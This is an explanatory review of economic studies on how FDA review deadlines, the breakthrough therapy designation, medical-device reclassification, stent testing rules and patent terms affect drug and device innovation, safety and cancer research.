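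John Vernon and his co-authors looked at whether faster approvals raised research spending at seven large American drug companies in the 1990s. They found that a 10% cut in approval times was associated with a 0.9 to 1.7% rise in research spending. But they used one average approval time for each year, which left them with nine observations, too few to separate the effect of the 1992 Prescription Drug User Fee Act from other changes in that decade.

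Chorniy and colleagues compared diseases instead of years. They calculated review times by disease category for the 171 drugs that the FDA approved between 1999 and 2005, then counted the drugs that companies had in trials or under review in 2006. Reviews took 466 days on average and ranged from 46 to 1,827 days. In categories where review took about 78 days longer, companies had one fewer drug in development, against an average of about nine. The 2021 journal version rounds this to one fewer drug for every three additional months of review.

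This is a surprisingly strong response. A 17% longer review goes with 11% fewer drugs, whereas Vernon's estimate implies that research spending would fall by less than 3%. At the 11% cost of capital that Chorniy and colleagues quote, a 78-day delay lowers the present value of a drug's future sales by only about 2%. The company also loses 78 days of sales under patent, but those come years later and are worth less today.

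Difficult diseases may explain part of the pattern, since they can both slow reviews and discourage companies from developing drugs. Chorniy and colleagues tried to control for difficulty using the number of pages in each drug's review file. But page count, like most of their other controls, had no significant relationship with the number of drugs in development, so it may be a poor measure of difficulty. Cancer alone could also produce much of the pattern, because companies had more drugs in development for solid tumours than for almost anything else and the cancer division was one of the fastest. The Manhattan Institute's comparison gives the study some support, since it suggests that some divisions are slow for reasons unrelated to the diseases they handle.

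Healthcare Economist (2020), a blog, raised two further problems. Companies choose projects years ahead, so reviews from 1999 to 2005 could have influenced only some of the drugs in development in 2006. The study also leaves out regulators in other countries, although companies plan for several markets at once. Faster reviews probably increased research, but the evidence gives little indication of how much.

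The clearest change was in the share of new drugs that went on sale first in the United States, which rose from 8% before the act to 25% in 1993–97, 47% in 1998–2002 and 50% in 2003–04. American patients got drugs sooner, but these figures do not show that more new drugs reached the market worldwide.

### Approvals just before the deadline

The deadlines affected the timing of FDA decisions. In *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion*, Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues (2012) studied 1,034 new drugs approved between 1950 and 2008. For each month of review, they estimated the chance that a drug still waiting would be approved. Under the six-month deadline, a priority drug's chance of approval in month six was eight times its chance in month four and twelve times its chance in month eight. There was no such peak before the act. For standard drugs, the peak came in month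 12, then moved to month 10 when the deadline changed from 12 months to 10.

This is consistent with Carpenter's earlier finding that the act had no effect beyond staffing. A deadline can speed up some decisions from month eight to month six and delay others that would have come in month four, leaving the average review time much the same.

Whether hurried decisions are worse is disputed. In March 2008 Carpenter, Evan Zucker and Jerry Avorn reported in the New England Journal of Medicine that drugs approved shortly before the FDA's review deadline were more likely to run into safety problems later (summarised in KFF Health News' *Medications Approved by FDA Under Deadlines Set by Congress*). The FDA objected that it could not reproduce the figures. FDA official Douglas Throckmorton added that the agency approved the vast majority of new drugs at or just before the deadline, according to Fierce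 Pharma's *On-deadline drug data disputed*.

Four months later, Carpenter published corrected figures. KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines* listed them alongside the original figures.

| Drugs approved 1993–2005 | Severe safety problem, original figures | Severe safety problem, corrected figures |
|---|---|---|
| Near the deadline (88 drugs in the corrected data) | 14% | 15% |
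| At other times (226 drugs in the corrected data) | 3% | 5% |

A drug counted as having a severe problem if it later left the market or received a "black box" warning, the FDA's strongest. Carpenter admitted missing four or five of these warnings and said the FDA's records omitted many more.

The corrected percentages correspond to about 13 drugs near the deadline and 11 at other times. If four of those 13 had the wrong approval date and belonged in the other group, the rates would be about 11% and 7%, a much smaller gap. The two sides also seem to have dated approvals differently, since 88 of 314 drugs is far from the vast majority that Throckmorton described.

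Even with perfect dates, the comparison could mislead. Some drugs are approved early because the evidence is unusually clear, and others late, after the company has supplied more data. Both kinds might be safer than average, which would make drugs approved near the deadline look worse even if nobody had rushed. Carpenter and colleagues partly addressed this problem in 2012. They controlled for the disease, the drug's novelty and the company's experience, and also compared drugs approved near the deadline with drugs approved at the same point in the review before deadlines existed. In their main analysis, the odds of a later black box warning were 3.3 times as high near the deadline, and the odds of a safety withdrawal were 6.9 times as high. They suspect that reviewers short of time skimp on the last stage, when the agency settles the warnings on the label.

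Schick, Lanthier and Clark Nardinelli, the FDA economist who had challenged the earlier study, also disputed the 2012 results in *Time Enough for Safety*. They wrote that the data contained clear errors and left out obvious influences on safety, and that the link was neither robust nor statistically significant once they corrected both problems.

Studies of faster review in general are also split. Three, including Berndt's, found no increase in the rate of drug withdrawals, but withdrawals are so rare that a modest increase would be hard to detect. In several papers, Mary Olson studied reports of harmful side effects, which are far more common, and found more of them after faster reviews. Henry Grabowski and Richard Wang also studied such reports and found no link with review speed.

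The deadlines could have made drugs less safe and still done more good than harm. Philipson's team estimated an upper limit on the harm from unsafe drugs that might have been approved because of the act, and it was well below their estimate of the benefits. Carpenter and colleagues also accept that the benefits of faster reviews could outweigh the harm.

### The Breakthrough Therapy designation

In 2012 Congress tried to shorten the trials themselves by creating the breakthrough therapy designation. A company can request it for a drug that treats a serious condition if early results in patients suggest a substantial improvement over existing treatments. If the FDA grants it, senior staff advise the company closely on its remaining trials, for instance on whom to enrol, what to measure and whether a comparison group is necessary. The FDA received no extra money for this.

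Breakthrough drugs reach the market faster than others, but they are also more promising, so a simple comparison would overstate the designation's effect. In *Regulatory Incentives for Innovation*, Chandra, Kao and colleagues (2022) tried to correct for this by comparing them with older drugs that would probably have qualified had the designation existed. They started with 396 new drugs that the FDA approved between 2006 and 2018, of which 60 had the designation. They used a matching procedure to pair each of the 60 with the most similar drug from before July 2012, based on the type of molecule, the disease area, the use of other fast-track programmes, safety warnings and whether the company was publicly listed. Several breakthrough drugs could share a match, so the comparison group contained 23 older drugs.

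They did the same for 167 recent drugs without the designation, which gave them 109 older matches. They then compared the change over time among breakthrough drugs with the change among ordinary ones, a difference-in-differences design. Ordinary drugs took longer to develop after 2012 than before, so part of the designation's estimated benefit is that breakthrough drugs avoided this general slowdown.

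Chandra and colleagues found that the designation cut the time to application by 23%, whether measured from the start of phase 2 or phase 3. Using a second method, they estimated savings of 532 days from the start of phase 2 and 356 days from the start of phase 3. Review time did not change, as expected for a programme that acts mainly on trials. Companies with little experience of bringing drugs to market gained the most in phase 3, probably because they had the most to learn from the FDA's advice.

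The trials were no smaller, but they were simpler. Breakthrough drugs were 16 percentage points less likely to have phase 3 trials that assigned patients to treatments at random, and 45 points less likely to have double-blind trials, in which neither patients nor doctors know who is getting the drug. The legal standard for approval was the same, but the FDA accepted different evidence. Chandra and colleagues defend this for some diseases. If tumours that never shrink on their own shrink after treatment, a comparison group adds little, and patients may refuse to join a trial in which they might not get the new drug.

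The safety measure was the number of side-effect reports per prescription during a drug's first two to six months on the market. There was no detectable increase for breakthrough drugs, and a rise of more than 20% could be ruled out. This measure covers only harms that appear quickly. It does not show whether the drugs worked as well as randomised trials would have required, and effectiveness is where simpler trials are most likely to let a weak drug through.

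The study's design could exaggerate the time saved. A drug needs impressive early results to get the designation, and drugs with large effects can often be shown to work in simpler trials. Some of the older drugs used as matches were probably less impressive, because the matching did not account for how well drugs worked in early trials. Chandra and colleagues also checked Fast Track, an older programme without the intensive advice, and found no fall in development times. That check does not rule out this bias, because a company can get Fast Track status on animal or laboratory results alone.

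The sample also ends in 2018. A drug that received the designation in 2014 appears only if it won approval within four years, so the slowest breakthrough projects are missing. Ordinary drugs faced no comparable time limit. When the researchers dropped approvals from before 2010 to make the older drugs more similar, the estimates stayed in the same direction, but the one measured from the start of phase 2 was no longer statistically significant. One of the four researchers, Kathleen Miller, works at the FDA. The designation probably shortens trials, though perhaps by less than 23%.

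### Time in review and time producing evidence

User fees and the Breakthrough designation both got drugs to patients sooner, but they shortened different parts of the process.

| Change | What got shorter | Months saved |
|---|---|---|
| User fees and deadlines, standard drugs, 1993–2003 | Review | 8.3 |
| User fees and deadlines, priority drugs, 1993–2003 | Review | 6.8 |
| Breakthrough designation, from the start of phase 3 | Producing evidence | 11.7 |
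| Breakthrough designation, from the start of phase 2 | Producing evidence | 17.5 |

The review figures give the whole fall in the median, and the act may not explain all of it. The breakthrough figures estimate the effect of the designation itself. The last row includes the months in the row above it.

Trials are over by the time a regulator reviews a drug, so more reviewers can speed up the review without reducing what is known about the drug, at least until a deadline cuts into the final checks. Shortening the trials can reduce that knowledge, because the trials produce it. Advice that spares a company a badly designed trial saves time without losing knowledge, but dropping a comparison group saves time by accepting weaker evidence. Chandra and colleagues could not tell how much of the time saved came from each.

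User fees may have shortened trials too. They paid for meetings at which companies could ask the FDA about their plans. By 2004 there were about nine of these meetings every working day. Requests for the agency to check a trial design in advance rose almost fivefold between 1999 and 2004. The estimates of the act's effect cover only review time, so they would leave out any time saved in trials.

There is now much less review time left to cut. In June 2025 the FDA announced a national priority voucher, which promises selected companies a decision within one to two months instead of the usual ten to twelve. If a drug needs ten and a half years from first human trial to approval, cutting a ten-month review to two months saves about 6% of the total. For a priority drug, which would otherwise get a six-month review, the saving is about 3%. Part of even that saving comes from when the clock starts,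 because companies must submit their manufacturing data and draft label at least 60 days before the final application. The FDA also chooses which drugs get a voucher, so simply comparing their approval times with those of other drugs would run into the same problem that Chandra and colleagues faced with breakthrough therapies.

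## Medical devices moved to lighter rules

User fees sped up the FDA's review of evidence, and the breakthrough designation made the evidence quicker to gather. For some types of medical device, the agency went further and stopped requiring much of the evidence. It left similar types under the old rules, so researchers can compare the two groups. Peltzman, by contrast, had to forecast what drug companies would have done without the 1962 amendments.

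### Three classes of device

Congress gave the FDA broad authority over medical devices in 1976, after the Dalkon Shield, an intrauterine contraceptive, injured several thousand women. The agency sorts devices into several thousand types, such as "daily-wear soft contact lens", and puts each type in one of three classes by risk. The table is based on Rogers (2025), *Regulating the Innovators*, except for the 54-month figure, which comes from the Mercatus Center (2019), a free-market research centre.

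| Class | Share of types | What a company must usually do before selling | Average cost | Average delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I (low risk) | 41% | Register its factory | A small fee | Under a month |
| II (moderate risk) | 56% | Show that the device is "substantially equivalent" to one already on sale | $24 million | 10 months |
| III (high or unknown risk) | 2% | Show in clinical trials that the device is safe and effective | $75 million | 54 months |

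The two large cost figures come from a 2010 survey of 204 companies, most of them young, which reported their own spending. A careful company would have done some of the testing anyway, so the figures overstate what the rules add. The 54 months also include time spent waiting for a decision by Medicare, the public insurer for older Americans. The Mercatus Center put the equivalent wait in Europe at 11 months.

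As with drugs, producing the evidence takes longer than reviewing it. *Characteristics of Pivotal Trials and FDA Review of Innovative Devices* (Rising and Moscovitch, 2015) found that the main trials for 27 devices that the FDA had given priority took a median of three years. *Market of First Launch for High-Risk Therapeutic Medical Devices* (Kadakia, Lalani and colleagues, 2024) found that the FDA took a median of just under one year to review Class III treatment devices.

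### Which devices changed class

The FDA can move a device type to a lower class once it understands the risks better. Parker Rogers, an economist at Indiana University, collected all such changes between 1980 and 2015. His main sample includes 12 types that the agency moved from Class III to Class II on its own initiative. These include soft and rigid contact lenses for daily wear, digital mammography systems, spinal fusion implants, artificial blood vessels and machines that break up kidney stones with shock waves. He also studied a much larger group of device types, including hospital beds and ventilator tubing, that the FDA moved from Class II to Class I in 1996 and 1998.

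He excluded from the main sample 17 device types that moved from Class III to Class II at companies' request. Companies have most reason to ask when they already have a product in mind, so including these types would exaggerate the effect of the lighter rules. Patenting in those types jumped in the year of the announcement, and the long-run rise was more than twice as large as in the main sample.

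The comparison is also valid only if the timing of the changes was unrelated to new technology. Rogers argues that it was unrelated, because the dates depended on paperwork and legal deadlines. The FDA took about ten years to reclassify daily-wear contact lenses because the evidence it needed was in companies' confidential applications. It reclassified artificial blood vessels while clearing a backlog of old cases, as a 1997 law required. For the 1996 changes, it scored devices partly on past injuries and did not publish the cutoff. In the decade before a change, patenting in the affected device types followed the same trend as in the comparison types, so companies do not seem to have anticipated the changes years ahead.

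Rogers used three comparison groups. His preferred one matches each reclassified device type with the two types that had the most similar record over the previous five years and never changed class. The second consists of devices for similar conditions, such as extended-wear contact lenses, which stayed in Class III when daily-wear lenses moved. The third consists of types that the FDA reclassified only years later.

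### More patents and more companies

The table shows yearly averages per device type before the change, and how much more they rose than in each comparison group.

| | Before | Rise against matched types | Rise against similar devices | Rise against types moved later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Class III to II** | | | | |
| Patents | 8.3 | 11.6 | 24.9 | 23.5 |
| Devices submitted to the FDA | 0.95 | 3.0 | 3.2 | 3.1 |
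| Companies submitting their first device | 0.07 | 0.42 | 0.45 | 0.44 |
| **Class II to I** | | | | |
| Patents | 16.5 | 10.4 (not significant) | 32.3 | 34.8 |
| Companies new to patenting in the type | 7.5 | 5.4 | 11.7 | 12.7 |

Rogers's headline range of 140 to 315% comes from the matched device types, where patents rose by 140% and submissions by 315% after the move from Class III to Class II. The number of companies submitting their first device rose by 600%, from one every 14 years for a typical device type to about one every two years. Submissions rose by about 850% among companies with little experience of FDA procedures and by about 50% among the most experienced companies.

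Submissions jumped as soon as the lighter rules took effect, partly because companies could bring out products they had shelved or were already selling in Europe. Those products gave American patients more choice but did not move the worldwide frontier. Patents rose gradually, as one would expect if companies had started new research. The new patents received two to three times as many citations and were worth about twice as much, judging by how share prices reacted. Patenting did not fall significantly for related device types, so there is little sign that companies had merely switched researchers from one device to another.

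The size of the increase in patents is less certain than its direction. Rogers found patents by searching for words in the FDA's descriptions of each device type, which also picks up drugs and other products used alongside a device. When he kept only patents that an AI model classed as devices, the absolute rise shrank by about a third, though it was larger relative to the lower starting level. The estimate also depends on whether the analysis compares absolute or percentage changes. In percentage terms, patents rose by about 82% after a move from Class III to Class II, relative to the matched types.

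In the same version, the effect of moving from Class II to Class I nearly disappears. Patents rose by about 20% relative to the matched types, which is not statistically significant, and hardly changed or fell slightly relative to the other two groups. Rogers reports a 62% rise for this move, but his evidence is weak.

The evidence that prices fell after devices moved to Class I is somewhat better. Rogers reports that outpatient procedures using these devices became about 32% cheaper, but that estimate is in logarithms and converts to exactly 27%. It covers only the 15 device types that a language model could link to procedures. When human coders did the linking, the estimated fall was about 13%. Prices did not change measurably after devices moved from Class III to Class II.

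Rogers's figures have changed between drafts. An earlier version of *Regulating the Innovators* (Rogers 2023) reported 200% more patents and submissions after a move to Class II, a tenfold rise in new companies, 40% more patents after a move to Class I and a 25% fall in prices. Rogers also estimated that moving every Class II device type to Class I could be worth $132 billion a year. His Cato Institute brief on the paper, based on a draft from nine months earlier, had put that figure at $55 billion. In every version, the move from Class III to Class II led to much more innovation, but the exact percentages deserve little weight.

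None of these estimates covers radically new devices. The FDA puts a markedly new device in Class III by default and lowers its class only after evidence has accumulated. All the types that moved to Class II were already established, and the agency chose them because they had turned out to be less risky than others in their class. Rogers says his estimates describe improvements to existing technologies, which can be valuable. A soft contact lens patent filed after the change, for example, was worth about $930 million. The study cannot show what would happen if a regulator relaxed its rules for a device nobody had used before.

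### Injuries and lawsuits

After devices moved from Class III to Class II, reported hospitalisations rose by about three a year per device type, from a base of 0.25. Rogers's conclusion that severe injuries did not increase under lighter regulation is therefore too reassuring for this move. The rise is statistically significant compared with the matched types, and about as large but less precisely estimated compared with the others. It could reflect more devices in use, even if each device were as safe as before, but Rogers could not check this because he could link only three of the 12 types to the number of procedures.

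The move from Class II to Class I had the opposite result. Hospitalisations were 61 to 71% lower than predicted from the comparison groups, and deaths also seem to have fallen. Product recalls began to drop about seven years after the change, eventually by around half. Manufacturers' injury reports entered the FDA's database in 1996, just as the first of these changes took effect, which could have distorted the comparison, but reports from hospitals and others outside the industry also fell.

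Rogers attributes this to legal liability. In the 1990s, a company whose Class II device had passed FDA review could often use that review to defeat an injured patient's lawsuit. Class I devices get no such review, so companies lost this defence when their devices moved to Class I. Larger possible damages gave them more reason to make their products safe.

If he is right, large companies should have responded more than small ones, because a small company can escape a huge damages award by going bankrupt. He found that they did. Among the largest companies, the chance of filing a patent that mentioned safety rose by more than 150%, and serious injuries fell more than at small companies. Another test came in 2015, when the FDA moved more than 200 types of device from Class II to Class I, but by then most of their makers could already be sued. Injuries did not change, and neither did recalls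 over the next eight years.

Marginal Revolution's *FDA Deregulation Increases Safety and Innovation and Reduces Prices* (2022), a post on an economics blog, offers a rival explanation, that innovation itself makes devices safer. Because a Class II device must resemble an older one, companies avoid newer and better technology that could put their clearance at risk. After the 2015 change, the number of new companies filing patents nearly doubled within two years, a much faster response than in the 1990s. If innovation were enough to make devices safer, injuries should have fallen. However, the benefits may have needed more time to appear, since recalls took seven years to fall after the earlier changes.

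A court ruling complicates Rogers's account because it may have caused some of the improvement in safety. In 1996 the US Supreme Court decided in *Medtronic v. Lohr* that Class II devices had much less protection from lawsuits, so makers of the devices that moved in 1998 had lost much of their protection before the FDA acted. The ruling also exposed makers of devices that stayed in Class II until 2019. Compared with those devices, the ones reclassified in 1998 still had fewer life-threatening incidents, but the difference in hospitalisations was only marginally significant and the difference in deaths was not significant. Liability probably explains part of the safety gain, but the ruling makes it hard to say how much of that gain came from deregulation.

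Lawsuits also restrain small companies least, and these companies increased their patenting most after both kinds of change. Rogers suggests requiring small companies to carry liability insurance, so that insurers would have a reason to check their safety.

He also found that device types that were older when they changed class became safer. On his fitted line, a move to Class II stops increasing the share of serious injuries once a type is about 30 years old, and a move to Class I once it is about 63. The first threshold is very rough because it rests on fewer than 30 device types, but the pattern fits the idea that testing before sale is most useful while nobody knows how a device can fail.

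### Being first in a new category

Ariel Stern of Harvard Business School compared the first company to win approval in a new category of high-risk device with the companies that followed, in *Innovation under Regulatory Uncertainty* (2017). The pioneers spent 34% longer in the approval process, an extra 7.2 months, which implies about 28 months for a pioneer and 21 for a follower. By Stern's rough estimate, the delay costs a pioneer at least 7% of what it spends to bring the device to market. Earlier studies of drugs, by contrast, had found that being first was an advantage.

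Stern found that pioneers' longer waits had little to do with the novelty of their technology. FDAnews' *Regulatory Uncertainty Slows Approvals of Novel Devices* gives her example of implantable defibrillators, which the FDA first approved in 1983. From 1998 some modified versions received a new product code, and the first of these still faced a delay, although the agency had been reviewing defibrillators for years. The companies lacked a clear statement of what the FDA wanted for the new category.

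Stern (2014) estimated, in a conference version of *Innovation Under Regulatory Uncertainty*, that later companies' approval times fell by about 40% when the FDA published such a statement. FDAnews lists reductions of 6.6 months for drug-coated stents, 5.5 for other stents, 4.9 for catheters that destroy faulty heart tissue and 2.8 for heart valves.

Some of these time savings might have come without the guidance documents, because the FDA tends to write guidance after it has learned from several applications, and that experience would speed up later reviews anyway. But the defibrillator example suggests that experience alone is not enough. Like the FDA's advice on trial design, guidance can save time without weakening the evidence.

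A longer wait for pioneers could also affect which companies try to be first. Stern found that the share of financially constrained companies was 25 to 52% lower among pioneers than among followers. Small companies made up 7 to 17% of device pioneers, compared with 36 to 55% of drug pioneers. This is consistent with small companies letting others go first because they cannot afford the delay. But new high-risk devices may also require more money for reasons unrelated to the FDA, and Stern's comparison does not separate the two explanations.

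Newer devices show a similar gap. *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* reports that in 2024 the median wait was 151 days for devices cleared as equivalent to an older one and 372 days for those approved through a separate route for new types of low or moderate risk. The two groups contain different products, so the gap may reflect harder questions about the new types as well as the lack of an earlier device to compare them with.

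### What stricter testing costs and gives buyers

In *Regulating Innovation with Uncertain Quality* (2020), Matthew Grennan and Robert Town examined whether the extra evidence was worth the wait. They studied coronary stents, small mesh tubes that hold open a narrowed heart artery, between 2004 and 2013. In those years, the FDA required proof that a stent was effective, usually from a large randomised trial. In Europe, private certification companies checked mainly that a stent was safe and worked as designed.

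| Coronary stents, 2004–2013 | United States | European Union |
|---|---|---|
| Products with a published trial before launch | 86% | 20% |
| Median number of patients in trials | 1,313 | 280 |
| Median total length of trials | 28 months | 19 months |
| Average number of products on sale | 11 | 39 |

Stents that reached both markets arrived in Europe an average of 10 months earlier than in the United States, and drug-coated stents arrived 17 months earlier. Four out of five European stents never reached the United States, although they made up only 23% of the stents that European doctors used. Grennan and Town estimate that European buyers' gains from stents grew by 10% over the period because of greater variety rather than better average quality.

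To measure the value of American testing, Grennan and Town compared how European hospitals used stents that were in American trials at the time and stents that were not. Doctors were equally uncertain about both groups at launch, judging by how much usage varied. As the trials went on, usage of the stents in them rose and became steadier. Neither happened with the other stents, so doctors apparently learned from the trials and very little from everyday use. Grennan and Town note that nobody was systematically collecting data linking each stent to patient outcomes.

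They then modeled the trade-off in trial length. A longer trial recruits more patients and gives a more precise estimate of how well the stent works, which doctors value because they dislike risk. It also delays the stent and costs about $1.6 million a month, so fewer products come to market. In the model, the combined gains to buyers and manufacturers are largest when trials last at least 16 to 17 months longer than Europe required. American policy was statistically indistinguishable from that optimum. Europe could have raised total gains by 3 to 7% by testing more.

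Europe also benefited from the stricter American rules because it could use the results of American trials. In the model, if the United States had adopted Europe's lighter standard, Europeans would have lost those results and, with them, 6.4% of their gains from stents. Comparing the two places therefore makes the lighter system look better than it would have been on its own.

In the model, the best trial length falls as trials become more expensive and rises as existing products improve, because patients lose less by waiting when a good stent is already available. Better monitoring after launch could also replace some testing. In what Grennan and Town present as an extreme case, where monitoring taught doctors as much as trials do and cost nothing extra, total gains would rise by 15 to 18%. On an LSE blog, they urge caution in applying their stent results to other products.

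Companies have continued to launch many devices abroad before bringing them to the United States. Kadakia and colleagues found that 184 of 230 high-risk treatment devices that the FDA approved between 2013 and 2023 had gone on sale abroad first. Where the dates were known, the median gap was 5.1 years. The number launched first in the United States rose from 2 in 2013 to 12 in 2023. Europe has tightened its rules since the period that Grennan and Town studied. *The European Medical Device Ecosystem*, a recent review, describes a model in which slower assessment weakens companies' incentive to develop devices by using up time under patent.

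Their study also leaves out the effect of testing rules on earlier research. The model takes as given the stents that companies developed far enough to sell in Europe. If the prospect of an expensive American trial led a company to drop an idea before that point, the stent appears in neither market's data, and the model understates the harm from the American rules.

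## Cancer drugs and the length of trials

Companies sometimes drop a drug because the trial would take too long, and these projects leave no record. Budish, Roin and Williams (2015), in *Do Firms Underinvest in Long-Term Research?*, looked for them indirectly by comparing the kinds of cancer that companies study with the kinds they neglect. In the five years before they wrote, the FDA approved eight new drugs for lung cancer, all for patients with the most advanced form. It had never approved a drug to prevent lung cancer, and had approved only six to prevent cancer of any kind. Budish and colleagues asked whether long trials had led companies to focus on dying patients rather than early disease.

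### How a patent penalises a long trial

A patent lasts 20 years from filing. Drug companies usually file when they discover a molecule, because a rival might otherwise file first, so each year of testing uses up a year of protection. Cancer trials take longest when patients live longest, since a company normally has to show that its drug extends life. Budish and colleagues compare two prostate cancer trials published in 2011. A company funded a 3-year trial in patients whose cancer had spread through the body. The US government's National Cancer Institute funded an 18-year trial in patients whose cancer was still confined to the area of the prostate.

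Suppose a company discovers three drugs and patents them on the same day. Each costs $1.5 billion to develop and earns $200 million a year until the patent expires, when cheap copies end the profits. Besides its main trial, each drug needs five years of other work, including two years of early trials. Doctors will use all three until year 40.

| | Advanced cancer | Early cancer | Prevention |
|---|---|---|---|
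| Main trial | 3 years | 10 years | 14 years |
| On sale from | Year 8 | Year 15 | Year 19 |
| Years of use by patients | 32 | 25 | 21 |
| Years on sale under patent | 12 | 5 | 1 |
| Profit under patent | $2.4 billion | $1.0 billion | $0.2 billion |
| Years under patent with the US extension | 14 | 10 | 6 |
| Profit with the US extension | $2.8 billion | $2.0 billion | $1.2 billion |

Without the extension, only the drug for advanced cancer earns back its cost. Patients get 22% fewer years of use from the early-cancer drug than from the advanced-cancer drug, but the company gets 58% fewer years of protection. Society also has some reason to prefer the quicker project, but much less than the company does.

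The extension comes from the Hatch-Waxman Act of 1984, which adds half a year of patent life for each year in trials. It can add at most five years and cannot bring protection after approval above 14 years. In the example, it saves the early-cancer drug but not the preventive one. Since 2010, some biologic drugs, which are made in living cells, have also had 12 years of protection from the date of approval, which should make long trials less of a deterrent to developing them.

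Companies may also neglect slow projects because their managers care too little about distant profits. Budish and colleagues could not tell how much of this neglect comes from impatience and how much from patents.

Gaessler and Wagner (2019), in *Patents, Data Exclusivity, and the Development of New Drugs*, tested the effect of patents separately. They followed 920 drug candidates whose patents rivals had challenged at the European Patent Office. A company that loses its patent still has a fixed period after approval when makers of copies may not use its trial data, but it often ends up with fewer protected years. Companies may fight harder for promising drugs, which would distort a simple comparison. To avoid this, Gaessler and Wagner relied on chance differences in who decided each case, since the office is less likely to cancel a patent when the examiner who granted it takes part. They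 found that losing one year of protection lowered a drug's chance of approval by about 3.5%, relative to an average approval rate of 30.5%. These companies had already spent money on their drugs, so the effect on decisions to start a project is probably larger.

Companies can also file extra patents later in a drug's life. *Beyond the Pharmaceutical Patent Arms Race* (Durvasula and Ouellette, 2026) found that companies have filed many more of these over time, but that makers of copies have also challenged more of them. The average drug's time on sale without copies has hardly changed. Durvasula and Ouellette still consider it an open question how strongly research responds to patent length.

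### Fewer trials where patients live longer

Budish and colleagues used a registry of cancer trials from 1973 to 2011 that lists which patients could join each one. They matched it with US records of how long such patients survive.

| Patients | Alive after five years | Trials |
|---|---|---|
| Cancer has returned after treatment | Few (no exact figure) | 17,679 |
| Cancer has spread to distant organs | About 10% | 11,923 |
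| Cancer has spread nearby | About 50% | 10,404 |
| Cancer is confined to one place | About 70% | 6,083 |
| No cancer yet (prevention) | Not applicable | 523 |

They then divided cancers into 201 combinations of type and stage. Combinations with a five-year survival rate 10 percentage points higher had 8.7% fewer trials. The pattern was much the same when they adjusted for the number of patients and when they compared stages of the same cancer.

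Cancer research has continued to focus on patients with short expected survival. *Randomized Controlled Trials in Lung, Gastrointestinal, and Breast Cancers*, a 2022 review, reports that two thirds of such trials enrolled patients whose treatment was palliative, meaning that doctors did not expect to cure them. *Research Priorities and Resource Allocation in the Investigation of New Drugs* (2018) found contrary evidence in the world's poorest countries, where companies mainly sponsor trials for breast, lung, prostate and colorectal cancer, most of which have good survival rates. But these are also some of the most common cancers, and the study did not compare them with others that are about as common.

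There are other possible explanations besides long trials. Scientists may simply have fewer good ideas for treating early cancer. Doctors have also traditionally tried new drugs first on patients with advanced disease, according to *Surrogate endpoints in oncology* (2017). Counting trials also exaggerates the gap in spending, because an 18-year trial presumably costs far more than a 3-year one.

### Separating trial length from scientific difficulty

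Blood cancers offered a way to test these explanations. For leukaemias and lymphomas, the FDA accepts blood cell counts and bone marrow tests as surrogate endpoints, which are early signs that predict whether patients will live longer. A trial can therefore be short even if the patients live for many years. Among the drug approvals from 1990 to 2002 that Budish and colleagues could check, 92% of those for blood cancers relied on surrogate endpoints, compared with 53% for other cancers.

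If long trials deter research, blood cancers should have many more trials than other cancers when patients live long, but about the same number when patients die quickly, because a substitute measure then saves little time. The data fit both predictions. A survival rate 10 percentage points higher went with about 11% fewer trials for other cancers but about 12% more for blood cancers. Among the deadliest cancers, blood cancers and other cancers had similar numbers of trials.

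Among the deadliest cancers, blood cancers and other cancers attracted similar numbers of trials. This is the best evidence that trial length matters separately from scientific difficulty, because if blood cancers were simply easier to study, they should have attracted more trials at every level of survival. The test cannot exclude the possibility that the science is easier only for blood cancers with long survival. The data also include few blood cancers, and over half of the approvals for other cancers used substitute measures too, so the two groups differ only in degree.

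The rise in trials for blood cancers is puzzling, because without differences in trial length, the number of trials should not depend on survival. Perhaps patients who live longer take a drug for longer and so bring in more money. If that is also true of other cancers, the figures understate how much long trials deter companies.

Fewer trials for slow diseases need not be a mistake, because a government would also like results sooner. Budish and colleagues therefore compared publicly and privately funded trials. Where survival was 10 percentage points higher, there were 8.6% fewer publicly funded trials and 13% fewer privately funded ones. Public bodies paid for essentially all of the roughly 120 trials with a known sponsor that lasted more than 20 years, but the sponsor is unknown for about half of all trials. Public funders may also deliberately fill gaps that companies leave, in which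 case the difference between the two groups overstates how far companies depart from what society would choose.

The history of the six approved preventive drugs is consistent with this pattern. Companies developed four of them using substitute measures, such as infection with the virus that causes cervical cancer. The other two, including tamoxifen for women at high risk of breast cancer, relied mainly on public funding.

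Budish and colleagues used the blood-cancer comparison to estimate that cutting a year from the wait before sale would raise research by 7 to 23%. Chorniy and colleagues found 11% fewer drugs for a 78-day delay in review, which would imply a change of about 50% for a full year. The much smaller cancer estimate adds to the doubts about Chorniy and colleagues' finding.

A company cannot easily escape this pressure by moving abroad, because patents last 20 years in most countries, and the American, European and Japanese regulators have worked since 1990 to align their test requirements. The neglect of early cancer therefore affects the worldwide frontier as well as the American market.

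### The estimate of life-years lost

Between 1973 and 2003, survival improved more for blood cancers than for other cancers that started with the same survival rate. Budish and colleagues calculated that if the other cancers had improved as much, five-year survival would have been 13.2 percentage points higher on average. In their data, a rise in five-year survival from 0 to 100% corresponds to 8.1 more years of life, so 13.2 points adds 0.132 × 8.1, or 1.07 years per patient. That is about 890,000 life-years for all Americans diagnosed in 2003, worth $89 billion at $100,000 per life-year.

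This estimate is very uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval of $7 billion to $172 billion, or about 70,000 to 1.7 million life-years. Earlier diagnosis can also make patients appear to survive longer even if they don't live any longer, but Budish and colleagues found a similar pattern when they used death rates instead.

The figure depends on every cancer having a substitute measure as good as a blood count. For most cancers nobody had found one, so the FDA could not have saved those life-years just by relaxing a rule. For heart disease, the Framingham Heart Study, which the US government funded for decades, identified high blood pressure and cholesterol as major risks. After further trials confirmed this, the FDA let companies test heart drugs on those two measures, which take far less time to observe than heart attacks and deaths. No single company had much reason to pay for such a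 study, since its rivals would have gained as much from the results.

### Substitute measures that mislead

Like the Breakthrough designation, substitute measures save time by changing the evidence that the FDA accepts, but some of them are poor predictors of how patients will fare. The Institute for Progress' *Proxy Praxis* (2025) reports that the time until a tumour starts growing again predicts survival well in advanced colorectal cancer but poorly in breast cancer. The FDA used this measure to approve bevacizumab for breast cancer and later withdrew the approval. In 2021 the agency approved aducanumab for Alzheimer's disease because it cleared a protein from the brain, although large trials had already shown that this did not reliably slow mental decline. Three of the agency's advisers resigned, and the drug later left the market.

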